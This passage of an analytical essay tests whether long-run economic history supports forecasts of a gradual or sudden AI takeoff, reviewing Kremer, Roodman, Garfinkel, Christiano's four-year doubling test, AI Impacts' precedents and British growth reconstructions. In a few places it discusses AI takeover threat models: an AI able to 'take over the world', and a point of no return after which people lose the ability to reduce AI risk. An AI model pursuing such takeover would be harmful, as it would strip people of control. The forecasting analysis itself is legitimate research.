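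Kremer's full model includes an end to the acceleration. Technology improves faster as population grows, but population can only grow so fast. Once technology outpaces that limit, income per head starts to rise. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, partly because their time has become more valuable and partly because they spend more on educating each child. Better technology then no longer speeds up population growth, so the feedback that accelerated growth eventually ends without any shortage of food or land.

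The history of the curve therefore doesn't imply that acceleration will resume on its own. It would resume only if something turned output back into inventors. Machines that could do research would be one way, since a richer economy could build more of them without waiting for births. But ten thousand years of population estimates can't show whether AI can play this role.

### Garfinkel's criticism of the data

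In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that the ancient evidence can't support the curve. He tested the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming to the twentieth century, and found very little empirical support for it. He agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but sees almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend.

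Garfinkel's most striking finding is that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades before Kremer's paper. Kremer took them from a historical atlas of population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones and described the early figures as based on archaeological and anthropological evidence. The figures for this period supply seven of his 37 growth rates.

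Kremer knew that his sources might have built their own theories into the numbers. He argued that McEvedy and Jones seemed to picture population jumping after each great invention and then levelling off, so any bias should work against finding a smooth acceleration. Random errors should too, because underestimating a population makes it look small and its later growth look fast. This is a fair answer to the charge of bias, but it doesn't help much if the numbers contain hardly any information.

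Hanson's rival model has the same weakness, because De Long (1998) built the output series it uses on Kremer's population figures. The growth modes and the single curve are therefore fitted to largely the same guesses.

Garfinkel also refitted the equation above to population figures from 10,000 BC onward, adding later dates one at a time. B was not significantly greater than 0 until the data extended to about 1750. With data up to 1700, the range of uncertainty ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0, or plain exponential growth. When he gave more weight to longer intervals, B came out above 0 for most of the period, but this depended mainly on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that interval, the effect again disappeared until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

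He adds that Kremer's strong results for the full record can't distinguish steady acceleration from a single jump. In a world with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards, the regression would still give a positive B, because the economy is larger in the period when it grows faster.

The newer evidence Garfinkel considered comes from radiocarbon dating. Archaeologists count dated remains such as charcoal and human bones by period, correct for the greater loss of older remains, and use the totals as a rough guide to population. In many regions, the resulting curves show a large spike in growth within a particular few thousand years, followed by a flat or even declining stretch. The papers often link the spike to the start of intensive farming. This pattern looks more like a series of local jumps than a smooth acceleration, but Garfinkel judged this from published graphs and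 did no formal analysis. Alex Lintz was then working on a more rigorous analysis, which Garfinkel expected to supersede his own.

### Replies on parameters, later data and errors

Christiano's reply accepted much of the attack on the data. In Kremer's figures, population doubles about every 1,850 years from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and about every 1,130 years from AD 1 to 1500, which looks like acceleration. But if the population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of Kremer's 170 million, the doubling time was about 1,670 years before that date and 2,030 years after it, so growth slowed. Christiano thought an error of this size, a factor of 1.5, was easily possible, so he dropped the apparent acceleration between the two periods from his evidence.

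He did not think this favoured growth modes. Hanson's model, which uses several exponentials, has eight adjustable parameters, compared with four in Roodman's. Extra parameters improve the fit even when they correspond to nothing real. They also spread the model's initial plausibility over more possible versions, so each version deserves less belief before anyone looks at the data. Another commenter found this only mildly persuasive, arguing that what we know about similar systems should easily outweigh a difference in complexity.

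The more concrete dispute was about the years after 1500, for which the figures are better. Christiano pointed out that three exponentials fit this period very poorly, whereas the growth rate clearly rose gradually. Hanson's unnamed mode was meant to fix the same problem. Garfinkel answered that a phase transition spread over a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials, especially for the whole world, since industry reached different countries at different times. The figures are also less reliable than they look. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. And maize and potatoes from the Americas probably caused much of the population surge after 1500, which makes it a poor guide to the normal course of growth.

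Garfinkel seems right that growth between 1500 and 1900 can't show whether there was a long acceleration or a transition lasting a few hundred years, since both imply rising growth in that period. The two explanations imply different growth before 1500, where the data are worst.

Christiano and Garfinkel also count time differently. Christiano expects growth to speed up on a timescale set by its current doubling time, so he measures a period by how many doublings it contains. In Kremer's figures, population doubled five times between one million BC and 10,000 BC, not quite seven times from then to 1500, and nearly four times from 1500 to 1990. On his view, the disputed farming era is about a third of the relevant evidence, and a thousand flat years in antiquity mean little because population would hardly have doubled once. Garfinkel's unweighted regression gives each ancient interval the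 same weight as a modern one, and his weighted version gives more weight to longer intervals.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when an economy with any B above 0 still accelerates without limit. Roodman's own estimate is well below 1. Garfinkel's finding that B is significantly less than 1 is therefore not evidence against acceleration, but his finding that B might be 0 before 1750 is relevant to the question.

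Roodman also complained that Garfinkel and most other writers on the subject do not specify how the errors should behave. Any curve will "fit" history if the error term can absorb whatever is left over. The usual requirement is that errors be independent, so that a model that is too low in one century is no more likely to be too low in the next. Checking for independence can show that a curve has the wrong shape, and Roodman credits Kremer as the only earlier author to do it properly.

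Kremer's checks, however, suggest that the errors cluster in his four regressions on unevenly spaced data. The standard test for whether neighbouring errors resemble each other gives a value near 2 when they don't, and his regressions give values between 0.84 and 1.52. Roodman's run of high results in the nineteenth century is a similar warning, and it points towards a break.

### What each side gave up

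The two sides ended the exchange closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Garfinkel accepted that whether B is above 0 is the more important question, and that he had never explicitly said what evidence would count as confirming the curve. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon data are more or less useless for this purpose. After a commenter explained that genetic estimates measure something very different from the number of people alive, he agreed that they probably reveal little about population trends. He still leaned towards a phase transition, mainly because of arguments from economic historians, but called the two readings "at least comparably plausible" and said the evidence leaves us largely ignorant.

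Roodman said that growth may well be best described as a series of episodes, and that he puts significant weight on all of them being in the past. He still objects that nobody has written down a simple set of equations that produces such episodes. The nearest thing may be a model that combines the loop with the change in births, as *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) does. Roodman thinks Jones has gone furthest in calibrating such a model to history, starting in 25,000 BC. Karnofsky, who had relied on the accelerating pattern in his own writing, wrote on Cold Takes that past data fit it reasonably well, though ambiguously, and that he was far from confident.

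Christiano agreed that the dates and probabilities from Roodman's model are untrustworthy, partly because it treats successive doublings as independent, when a stagnant period probably makes another one more likely. He takes only "maybe, maybe not" from the long-run record about a coming takeoff, but that is still a big change from assuming that the future will resemble the last fifty years. Garfinkel doesn't reject this. He thinks that if growth has jumped twice in human history, the odds of at least one more jump should be above 50%, which is lower than the curve implies but still worrying.

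Christiano allows that growth can look discontinuous in world totals when a small group grows much faster than everyone else and nobody notices until it is a large part of the economy. He can imagine this happening with AI. If an automated sector doubled every one to two years, it would add at least 5 percentage points to annual growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy, and 10 points one or two years later. But he thinks this path would probably still include a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling.

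## Whether a slower doubling has always come before a faster one

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* proposes a test for gradual takeoff, which is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The test doesn't depend on a model of what drives growth, so anyone can apply it to the past by looking for fast doublings that no slower doubling preceded. AI Impacts did this in 2020 and found two, both around the beginnings of farming and neither during the Industrial Revolution. That fits the gradual reading of industrialization, but many different histories would pass the same test, and world output may be the wrong measure.

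### The argument behind the four-year test

The four-year doubling has to be complete before the one-year doubling starts. If the two periods could overlap, nearly every economy would meet the condition, because output normally doubles over any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling. Christiano expects the same ratio at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

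Christiano argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing economic growth and military capabilities almost as great as the better one would. Growth would therefore pass through the intermediate rates on its way up. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss this argument passage by passage.

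The argument depends mostly on the second step, for which Christiano gives several reasons. Developers try to make AI as useful as possible, so if general intelligence is very valuable, they will build it early, even if it is slow or expensive. Investors have a similar incentive. If it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it, because the investors would make enormous profits in the meantime. Christiano also expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, and he expects delays in putting AI to use to shrink gradually. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, rejects this step, arguing that a design with 95% of the technology often has far less than 10% of the impact.

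Christiano infers that the most powerful systems will appear in a world that AI is already visibly changing. People could try out safety measures on weaker systems, and policymakers would have time to understand what was happening. He adds that this period would last only a few years and that the world could easily fail to use it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the dispute, argues that if the takeoff is gradual, people working on AI safety should spend less effort on getting every technical detail right in advance and more on being able to influence governments and companies. In a sudden takeoff, the technical solutions have to be ready beforehand, and whoever builds the first very powerful system largely determines the outcome.

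Passing the test guarantees much less warning than this. World output could grow by 3% a year for three years and by about 83% in the fourth, completing a four-year doubling, and a one-year doubling could start immediately afterwards. People would then have had only one unusual year of warning. The test allows this path, although Christiano's two-step argument makes it unlikely. The test also gives no clear result if output never doubles within a year.

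### Two exceptions in the ancient record

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) generalized the rule to see whether a takeoff that failed the test would be unprecedented. It checked whether each doubling of world output that took n years came after a completed doubling that took no more than 4n years. Its estimates came from Wikipedia's table of gross world product as of August 2019, and most of those were De Long's.

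| Doubling | Length (n) | Limit for an earlier doubling (4n) | What came before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 6,000 years | 24,000 years | Probably no doubling that fast | Probable exception |
| 4000–3000 BC | 1,000 years | 4,000 years | No doubling that fast | Exception |
| AD 1300–1600 | 300 years | 1,200 years | A doubling in the 1,200 years to AD 1200 | Passes |

The first entry is inferred from very few data points. Output had grown by about $0.6 billion over the preceding 15,000 years and would have had to grow by another $1.8 billion to double. At the same pace, this would have taken 45,000 years, well over the 24,000-year limit.

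AI Impacts discusses the third entry because it is nearly an exception. Output did not double in the 1,200 years immediately before 1300, partly because it fell between 1100 and 1300. But any earlier doubling counts under the rule, and output had doubled by 1200. AI Impacts thinks this may be a different kind of case anyway, since the fast growth followed a decline.

The doubling after 1300 also helps to explain why industrialization doesn't appear in the list. Once output has doubled in 300 years, every later doubling that takes 75 years or more passes automatically. The Industrial Revolution could have failed only if output had gone from doublings lasting centuries to one lasting less than 75 years with nothing in between. In Hanson's fit, the doubling time only roughly halved over the nineteenth century, a much smaller change than the test rules out. Roodman's model did show a break in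 the nineteenth century, but the test allows a fourfold speed-up from one doubling to the next, so growth can depart a long way from its earlier trend and still pass.

### How much the count depends on bad data

Both exceptions fall between 10,000 and 3000 BC, where the data are weakest. De Long's series uses Kremer's early population figures, which Garfinkel traced to a single speculative paragraph. So the only two precedents for a fast takeoff, in Christiano's sense, are based mostly on guesses about the world's population in a few particular years.

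A 15% change to one estimate could be enough to remove the later exception. Suppose output exactly doubled from 10,000 to 4000 BC and again from 4000 to 3000 BC, growing steadily within each period. The doubling time then fell from 6,000 years to 1,000, a ratio of 6. If the estimate for 4000 BC were 15% higher and the other two were unchanged, the doubling times would be about 5,000 and 1,250 years, a ratio of about 4, which is low enough to pass. Christiano thought Kremer's figure for AD 1, about four thousand years later, could easily be wrong by more than 15%.

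The gaps between dates are a separate problem, because a series with one value per thousand years can't show a doubling that took three hundred years or whether growth within the gap was steady. The published count also carries a note from May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind it was "temporarily wrong", and the note was still there after the last update that September. AI Impacts doesn't explain the error or how it affects the count. Kokotajlo, the corresponding author, presents the results only as apparent exceptions.

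Christiano had meant the factor of four to be too large for any plausible historical episode to exceed. After someone pointed out the AI Impacts count, he agreed that he had been wrong. He was sceptical of the numbers and suspected that later revisions would make the early accelerations look milder, but he thought a fourfold speed-up would still not look especially strange. He revised his description of a takeoff that fails the test, saying it would probably be similar to the agricultural revolution, sped up 10,000 times.

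The historical record doesn't show that a sudden takeoff is impossible, or even clearly unprecedented. It contains two possible but doubtful precedents in many thousands of years. If they are real, they happened when the basis of the whole world economy changed, and forecasters who expect a great deal from AI think it will change again.

### What a smooth curve implies

On the accelerating curve, g = s × y^B, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. The doubling before an n-year doubling therefore lasted

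2^B × n years.

An economy on a perfectly smooth curve passes the four-year test if this is no more than 4n, which is true when B is at most 2. All the serious estimates of B are well below 2.

| B | Three doublings before a one-year doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Roodman's estimate) | 3.1, 2.1 and 1.5 years | Passes |
| 1 (Kremer's simplest theory) | 8, 4 and 2 years | Passes |
| 2 | 64, 16 and 4 years | Just passes |
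| 2.5 | 181, 32 and 5.7 years | Fails |

With B = 0.55, a four-year doubling comes well before the first one-year doubling, and growth is visibly extraordinary for a decade or so. With B = 2, output doubles in 16 years, a not very remarkable growth rate of about 4.4% a year, then in four years, then in one. Both economies pass the test, but people in the first get far more warning.

An exponential economy, with B = 0, would also satisfy the general rule, since each of its doublings takes as long as the last. So the absence of an exception during the Industrial Revolution is very weak evidence about which smooth model is right. It is compatible with Roodman's accelerating curve, with a B of 1, and with Garfinkel's phase transition spread over a few centuries.

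A failure would be more informative, and Hanson's forecast of a next growth mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks would produce one if the transition had the same gradual shape as the industrial one in his fit (a = 0.094). By his formula, output would grow by about 86% in the four years before the first one-year doubling began, which is less than a doubling, so the transition would narrowly fail. This assumes the old economy is already doubling every 6.3 years, as his fit requires. If it instead grew at 3.7% a year, the 2000–2019 average, output would grow by only about 40% in those four years and the failure would be clear. A transition can therefore have the shape that Hanson called smooth in the industrial case and still fail, because the new mode is so much faster.

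### Whether output is the right gauge

Kokotajlo doubts that economic output is what forecasters should watch. He cares about the point of no return, the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. New AI capabilities cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two may depend on different capabilities and come after different delays. If so, there is no particular reason to expect them at the same time, and he thinks anyone who does should argue for it.

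His examples show how the outcome could be settled while world output was still growing at its usual rate. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay that much for a brilliant strategist. Speeding up the whole economy probably requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Conquest can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Governments might also keep their best systems secret instead of selling them.

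Kokotajlo's historical precedent comes from just before the Industrial Revolution. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He thinks European dominance was by then very hard to reverse, though in AD 1000 it had been unclear which part of the world would dominate. Yet on Roodman's chart, world output in 1700 still seems to be on its trend since antiquity, and Kokotajlo dates the real acceleration in growth to about 1850. Christiano had described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo replied that, in that case, changes as drastic as the colonial conquests should come before any noticeable acceleration in output.

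Christiano answered that European growth was already extraordinary by 1700. He looked for the most reliable series and chose the Maddison Project's population figures for individual countries. Population is a fair guide to total output in a farming economy. He compared the annual growth rates in these figures with those in the less certain world estimates.

| Period | United Kingdom | Spain | World |
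|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, the population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, but the usual estimates of its actual growth are nearer 50-fold.

Kokotajlo's figures, again from Wikipedia, showed world output growing by 0.40% a year between 1650 and 1700. He thought an observer could not reasonably have suspected a new and faster kind of growth before 1700. He discounted the growth of 0.47% a year from 1300 to 1350 as recovery from earlier disasters. Christiano objected that growth was still unusually fast over the whole period from 1000 to 1500, which includes both the disasters and the recovery, even though the disasters should have lowered the average.

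Kokotajlo conceded that his imagined observer was "seeming pretty silly" and that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a wide gap between the point of no return and faster growth. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better gauge than world output, since those countries should speed up first. He still considered such a gap plausible for AI, and had said from the start that nobody should rely heavily on the colonial analogy. He suggested, for instance, that AI might correspond to the steam engine, and computers and the internet to ships and navigation.

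The Spanish figures seem to me the best reply left to Kokotajlo, and neither side made much of them.

Spain built the largest of the early American empires between 1500 and 1700, but in those two centuries its population grew more slowly than the world's and hardly faster than before. Christiano acknowledged that the acceleration in Spain was less marked. Spain's growth showed almost no sign of its power, while Britain's growth nearly tripled.

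Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less about how much warning a takeoff would give than about the history. In Christiano's modern version of the run-up to 1700, American output doubles in 15 years, faster than almost ever before, and then again in seven, and observers recognize a new kind of growth only at the end of the second doubling. He would not find that surprising. Kokotajlo imagined the seven-year doubling following a pandemic or a recession, so that respectable economists could call it catch-up growth until about the fifth year. Early signs of a takeoff could therefore appear in the statistics without people agreeing on what they meant.

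Kokotajlo later wrote that he stood by his argument against using output as a gauge. He reported that Christiano still expected output to speed up before the point of no return, partly because AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products did. Instead of the four-year test, Kokotajlo proposes asking directly about the period before the point of no return, including whether there are warning shots, how aware people are of the risk, and how many actors hold comparable power. These questions are closer to what people want to know, but records of past output don't contain the answers, so the historical comparison becomes much looser.

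A large change in technology can also have little effect on measured output. Suppose AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods ten times cheaper and leaves the other half alone. The basket's cost falls to 55% of what it was. If AI instead makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper, the cost falls to about 50%, so a thousandfold difference in what AI can do changes it by only five percentage points.

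### Christiano's odds since 2018

Christiano put the chance of an AI takeoff that fails the four-year test at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expects at 10–20%. Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70%, though he defined "fast" intuitively and not by the test.

In a later discussion, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano raised his estimate from 30% to 40–50%. The opening post argues that if AI's share of the economy starts tiny and grows very quickly, AI may have no major effect on world output until just before it becomes transformative. Output would then jump even though the technology had improved steadily.

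Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that, AI output was 1/81, so the total grew from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. That is just short of a doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make it a full one.

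The result depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. If it quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is half of human output. Total output has then grown by about 50% over the preceding four years, so the takeoff fails the test. If AI output grows 2.5-fold a year, total output has nearly tripled over the same period, and the takeoff passes easily. The dividing line is about a tripling each year, and Christiano thought AI output was growing faster than that when he wrote.

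He nonetheless gave several reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the model implies. People and AI complement each other to some extent, producing more together than the sum of what they produce separately, so AI starts to raise output earlier. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one such effect, AI handling short tasks before long ones, would be enough by itself. Computers and training runs are also inputs to AI progress, so doubling research labour would not double the research. And investment in AI can't keep rising at its recent pace once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

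Other considerations point the opposite way. Most AI labour might go into AI research, where only a small minority of people work, so progress could speed up once AI did the work of millions of people instead of billions. A commenter disputed the point about complementarity, arguing that it is low enough to ignore, but said they would think a slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind on this.

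Christiano now thinks that if takeoff fails the test, it will almost certainly do so narrowly, and he gives much more abrupt scenarios less than a 10% chance. The result could even depend on how accountants value AI research relative to other work, with some reasonable measures of output giving a pass and others a failure. He thought the biggest uncertainty was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. He considered a pass very likely if that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend heavily on how one counts the speculative value of AI companies.

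## What reconstructions of the British economy show about abruptness

Figures for world output before 1800 can't settle how quickly growth sped up. Britain provides better evidence because it has good records of wages, rents and population, which economists have used to estimate growth as far back as the thirteenth century. Over the past forty years or so, economists have lowered their estimates of the acceleration around 1800 and dated the start of growth earlier. Some measures still show a break in the early nineteenth century, but its size depends a lot on how economists model the economy.

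### Lower growth between 1760 and 1830

Older estimates, based on an output series by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, showed growth more than doubling at the start of the nineteenth century and then levelling off. In *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992), the economic historians Crafts and Harley restated a lower estimate that they had begun to work out separately about ten years earlier. They put growth at 1.0% a year from 1760 to 1801 and 1.9% from 1801 to 1831. The table compares Charles Feinstein's 1981 calculations from the Deane and Cole series with Crafts's 1985 figures, which are close to the 1992 estimate. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of growth not explained by increases in labour, capital and land.

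| Growth per year | Output, Feinstein | Output, Crafts | Productivity, Feinstein | Productivity, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1801–1831 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 1831–1860 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Much of the difference came from cotton and iron. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew 23-fold and iron output more than fourfold, while most other industries grew by between 40% and 200%. Walther Hoffmann's older index of industrial production gave industries without data the average growth rate of the others, which in effect doubled the weights of cotton and iron from 6% to 12% each. Harley corrected the weights and concluded that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century had been nearly twice as high as previously assumed. This higher starting point implies that the economy grew less to reach its nineteenth-century size.

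The revised figures look gradual because growth rises from each period to the next, whereas the older figures show a single increase around 1800. But the revised figures, like Broadberry's longer averages, can't be used to date the change precisely, and even the revised rate of output growth nearly doubles between the first period and the second.

### Productivity from wages and population

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, take a different route that reaches back to 1250. For most of that period the three economists rely mainly on wages and population, which they consider among the best measured of all economic series over so long a time. Their starting point is the Malthusian trap. In the simplest version of their model, the real wage is

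W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α,

where A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α measures how strongly crowding on the land pushes wages down.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate α from the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level. They get α = 0.70, which means that halving the population raises wages by about 62%.

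With α known, any change in wages that population doesn't explain counts as a change in productivity. Between 1300 and 1450 the English population halved and wages rose. By 1600 the population had recovered and wages had fallen again, and in 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. That could not have happened if productivity had grown since 1300. During the seventeenth century, wages began to exceed what the old relationship implied for the size of the population, and the gap kept widening.

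In the full model, which adds capital and days worked, productivity growth is zero until about 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. These rates are very slow by modern standards. Productivity takes about 350 years to double at 2% per decade and about 140 years at 5%.

The early growth hardly showed in wages. England's population grew by roughly 70% in the eighteenth century, which by the formula above would have cut wages by about 30% if nothing else had changed. The simple model puts productivity growth at 4% per decade, enough to raise wages by nearly 50% over the century. The two effects almost cancel, and real wages did stagnate. Economic historians call this Engels' Pause, after Friedrich Engels, who blamed it on capitalists keeping the gains. Someone judging the economy by wages would have seen little improvement for several generations and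 then a sharp rise after 1800.

Someone who noticed the growth of the seventeenth century would still have had trouble telling whether it would last, because temporary growth would have looked much the same in its early stages. Population responded very slowly to income in this period. Doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and half of the population lost in a plague was still missing more than a century later. A few centuries of modest productivity growth could therefore lift wages far above their old level, and wages would slowly sink back after that growth stopped. Bouscasse and colleagues use this to explain the "golden ages" that historians describe in earlier societies.

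### Why nearly flat rents matter

From the 1760s on, Bouscasse and colleagues let the importance of land change. Output is now

Y = A × Z^α × K^β × L^(1−α−β),

where K is capital and the exponents α and β can be different in each decade. Wages and population are no longer enough to estimate this version, because higher productivity and a smaller role for land would both raise wages.

Data on rents can distinguish between the two explanations. If landowners and workers are each paid what they add to output, total rents are a share α of output and total wages a share 1 − α − β, so the ratio of rents to wages is α/(1 − α − β). If wages grow quickly in total and rents don't, α must be falling relative to labour's share. In figures that draw on Crafts and Harley's work, total output grew about fivefold between 1760 and 1861. With a fixed amount of land and a constant α, rents would also have grown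 fivefold. They rose only modestly, even though labour and capital grew very fast, so land's share of output must have fallen a lot.

When land plays a smaller role in production, output grows faster as population rises, even if productivity stays constant afterwards. In an economy with only land and labour, doubling the population when land's share α is 0.7 raises output by 23% and cuts output per head by 38%. When α is 0.1, it raises output by 87% and cuts output per head by only 7%. The British population was growing fast, and this growth added much more to output than the same growth would have in 1600.

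Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to structural change. They measure productivity by how much more one decade's methods would produce than the previous decade's from the same inputs. Their index therefore counts as productivity growth what a new method adds to the output of inputs already in use. The extra output that comes later, because additional workers and machines no longer run into the limits of the land, counts as structural change. When they instead hold the land share constant, they find a much larger break in productivity in 1810.

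They think the main cause was coal. Food for people, feed for draught animals and firewood all need land, whereas a steam engine can burn coal from a mine that takes up very little. They reproduce Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales, in which total energy use in 1850 was more than ten times its 1700 level and coal supplied almost all of the increase. Flat rents alone wouldn't show that coal was the cause, because imported grain and cotton, grown on other countries' land, would also hold English rents down. Evidence from cities supports the coal explanation. The economists Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that nearness to coalfields accounted for a large part of the growth of European cities, but only after 1750.

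In this account, growth sped up when the economy stopped depending on an input it could not increase. This is the important part for forecasters, some of whom expect AI to end the economy's dependence on labour in the same way.

### How firm the dates are

The estimated date of the break, around 1600, is fairly uncertain. Bouscasse and colleagues allowed the break in their simple model to fall anywhere between 1550 and 1800. The most likely decade is the 1600s, but they estimate only a 59% probability that the change came before 1640 and a 73% probability that it came before 1680. After the break, growth rises slowly, from 3.2% per decade in 1600–1640 to 4.2% in 1640–1680 and 4.5% in 1680–1810, without a jump after either the Civil War or the Glorious Revolution of 1688.

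The model has two changes in the growth rate. Bouscasse and colleagues assume that the second, which represents the Industrial Revolution, happened in 1810, and they estimate how much faster growth was after that date than before it. Comparing their estimate with those from the simple model and the abstract of an earlier version of *When Did Growth Begin?* shows that it varies a great deal with the details of the model.

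| Version | Productivity growth per decade before the later break | After it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, land and labour only | 4% (1600–1810) | 19% (from 1810) | almost 5 times |
| Earlier version of the paper | 3% (1600–1760) | 6% (1770–1860) | 2 times |
| Published full model | 2% (1600–1800) | 5% (1810–1860) | 2.5 times |

In all three reconstructions, growth is zero at first and clearly accelerates later. The increase in growth ranges from a doubling to almost fivefold, and the date of the change varies by forty years.

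Another weak point is the assumption about land's share of the economy. Bouscasse and colleagues keep it constant until the 1760s, partly because the Industrial Revolution is traditionally dated from then and partly because their capital series begins in 1760. But in Wrigley's figures, coal already supplied about half of all energy in 1700, up from a tenth in 1560. If people were replacing firewood with coal on this scale, the economy had probably begun to depend less on land well before 1760, and the benefit would appear in the model as productivity growth. The productivity growth after 1600 and the declining dependence on land after 1760 might then be two stages of the same process, and the whole change would be more gradual than it appears in the model.

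The method also assumes that employers paid workers what they added to output. If employers had some power to underpay workers and lost it as the labour market became freer, wages would have risen for a reason unrelated to productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues think this process was probably slow and the error small, but the growth they measure is also slow. If workers received 80% of what they added in 1600 and all of it in 1800, that change alone would add about 1.1 percentage points per decade to measured productivity growth, more than a quarter of the 4% in the simple model.

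The finding of zero growth before 1600 doesn't rule out the slow acceleration that Kremer and Roodman propose. Kremer's population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4% per decade, or 13% over three centuries. That rate is within the simple model's uncertainty range of −1% to 2% per decade, so even the best medieval records aren't precise enough to distinguish a very slow upward trend from none at all.

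### Growth by constant amounts

These estimates all describe growth as a percentage. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) argues that productivity instead rises by a roughly constant amount each year. If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. Growth was therefore about 2.5% a year at the start and half that after forty years, when productivity had doubled.

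If productivity rises by a constant amount each year, then B = −1 in the accelerating curve, g = s × y^B, and the growth rate falls in proportion as the level rises. Roodman found the opposite for world output. Philippon, an economist at New York University, reconciles constant yearly gains with long-run acceleration by allowing the size of the gain to jump occasionally. In the United States he finds a single jump since 1890, around 1930, when industry was adopting electricity on a large scale.

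For Britain he finds two jumps in growth between 1600 and 1914. He has no direct measure of productivity for these centuries, so he uses income per head raised to the power of two-thirds, with the value for 1890 set at 1. The measure stays at about 0.4 until 1650. It then rises by 0.0014 a year until 1830, when it reaches about 0.7, and by 0.0058 a year until the First World War. In percentage terms, growth falls slowly from 0.35% a year in 1650 to 0.2% by 1830, then jumps to about 0.8% and falls slowly again to 0.5% by 1914. On this account, the change around 1830 is a real break and not the steep part of a long acceleration, because percentage growth had been slowing for nearly two centuries.

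The dates are approximate. Philippon places the first jump "somewhere between 1650 and 1700" and the second "around 1830". *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) repeats both dates without estimating them again, and describes the first as consistent with the findings of Bouscasse and colleagues. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who criticized Kremer's model.) The agreement is loose, since Bouscasse and colleagues think the change most likely came between 1600 and 1620. Working hours may explain part of the difference, because Philippon's measure counts longer hours as higher productivity, and he thinks people in England may have worked more from the later seventeenth century on.

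British data also can't show whether growth by constant amounts (the additive model) is the right description. When growth is this slow, a straight line and an exponential curve are almost the same over a decade or two, and Philippon finds that they forecast about equally well for 1600 to 1914. The evidence for the additive model comes from the twentieth century. Jones and colleagues compared ten-year forecasts of American productivity, starting with a 90% weight on the exponential model. The weights hardly moved until about the 1970s, after which nearly all the weight went to the additive model. The additive model also did better in almost all of the 23 countries they tested. It is therefore a serious description of growth between breaks, but neither model predicts the breaks themselves.

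Philippon estimates the chance of a new jump at 0.5% to 1% a year, or roughly 5% to 10% per decade. This estimate is an average over very few events and does not account for which technologies are coming. He links the jumps to technologies that improve many others, such as electricity. He argues that growth could be truly exponential only if discoveries directly improved the tools used to make more discoveries, and he thinks this is nearly impossible in services "short of a true AI revolution".

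His most useful result about warning is that a forecaster using the data available at the time would not have recognized the break of 1830 until about 1850. The delay depends partly on his method, because his forecasters update at about the speed of a 20-year moving average. A forecaster who updated faster would have noticed the break earlier, but would also have reported breaks that never happened.

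### How the answer depends on the measure

The Industrial Revolution looks quite different depending on what one counts, even when the sources are the same. These growth rates come from output and population figures based on Crafts's work and his joint work with Harley.

| Measure | Growth per year, 1700–1760 | Growth per year, 1760–1861 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | 0.6% | 2.3% | 3.5 times |
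| Total output | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.3 times |
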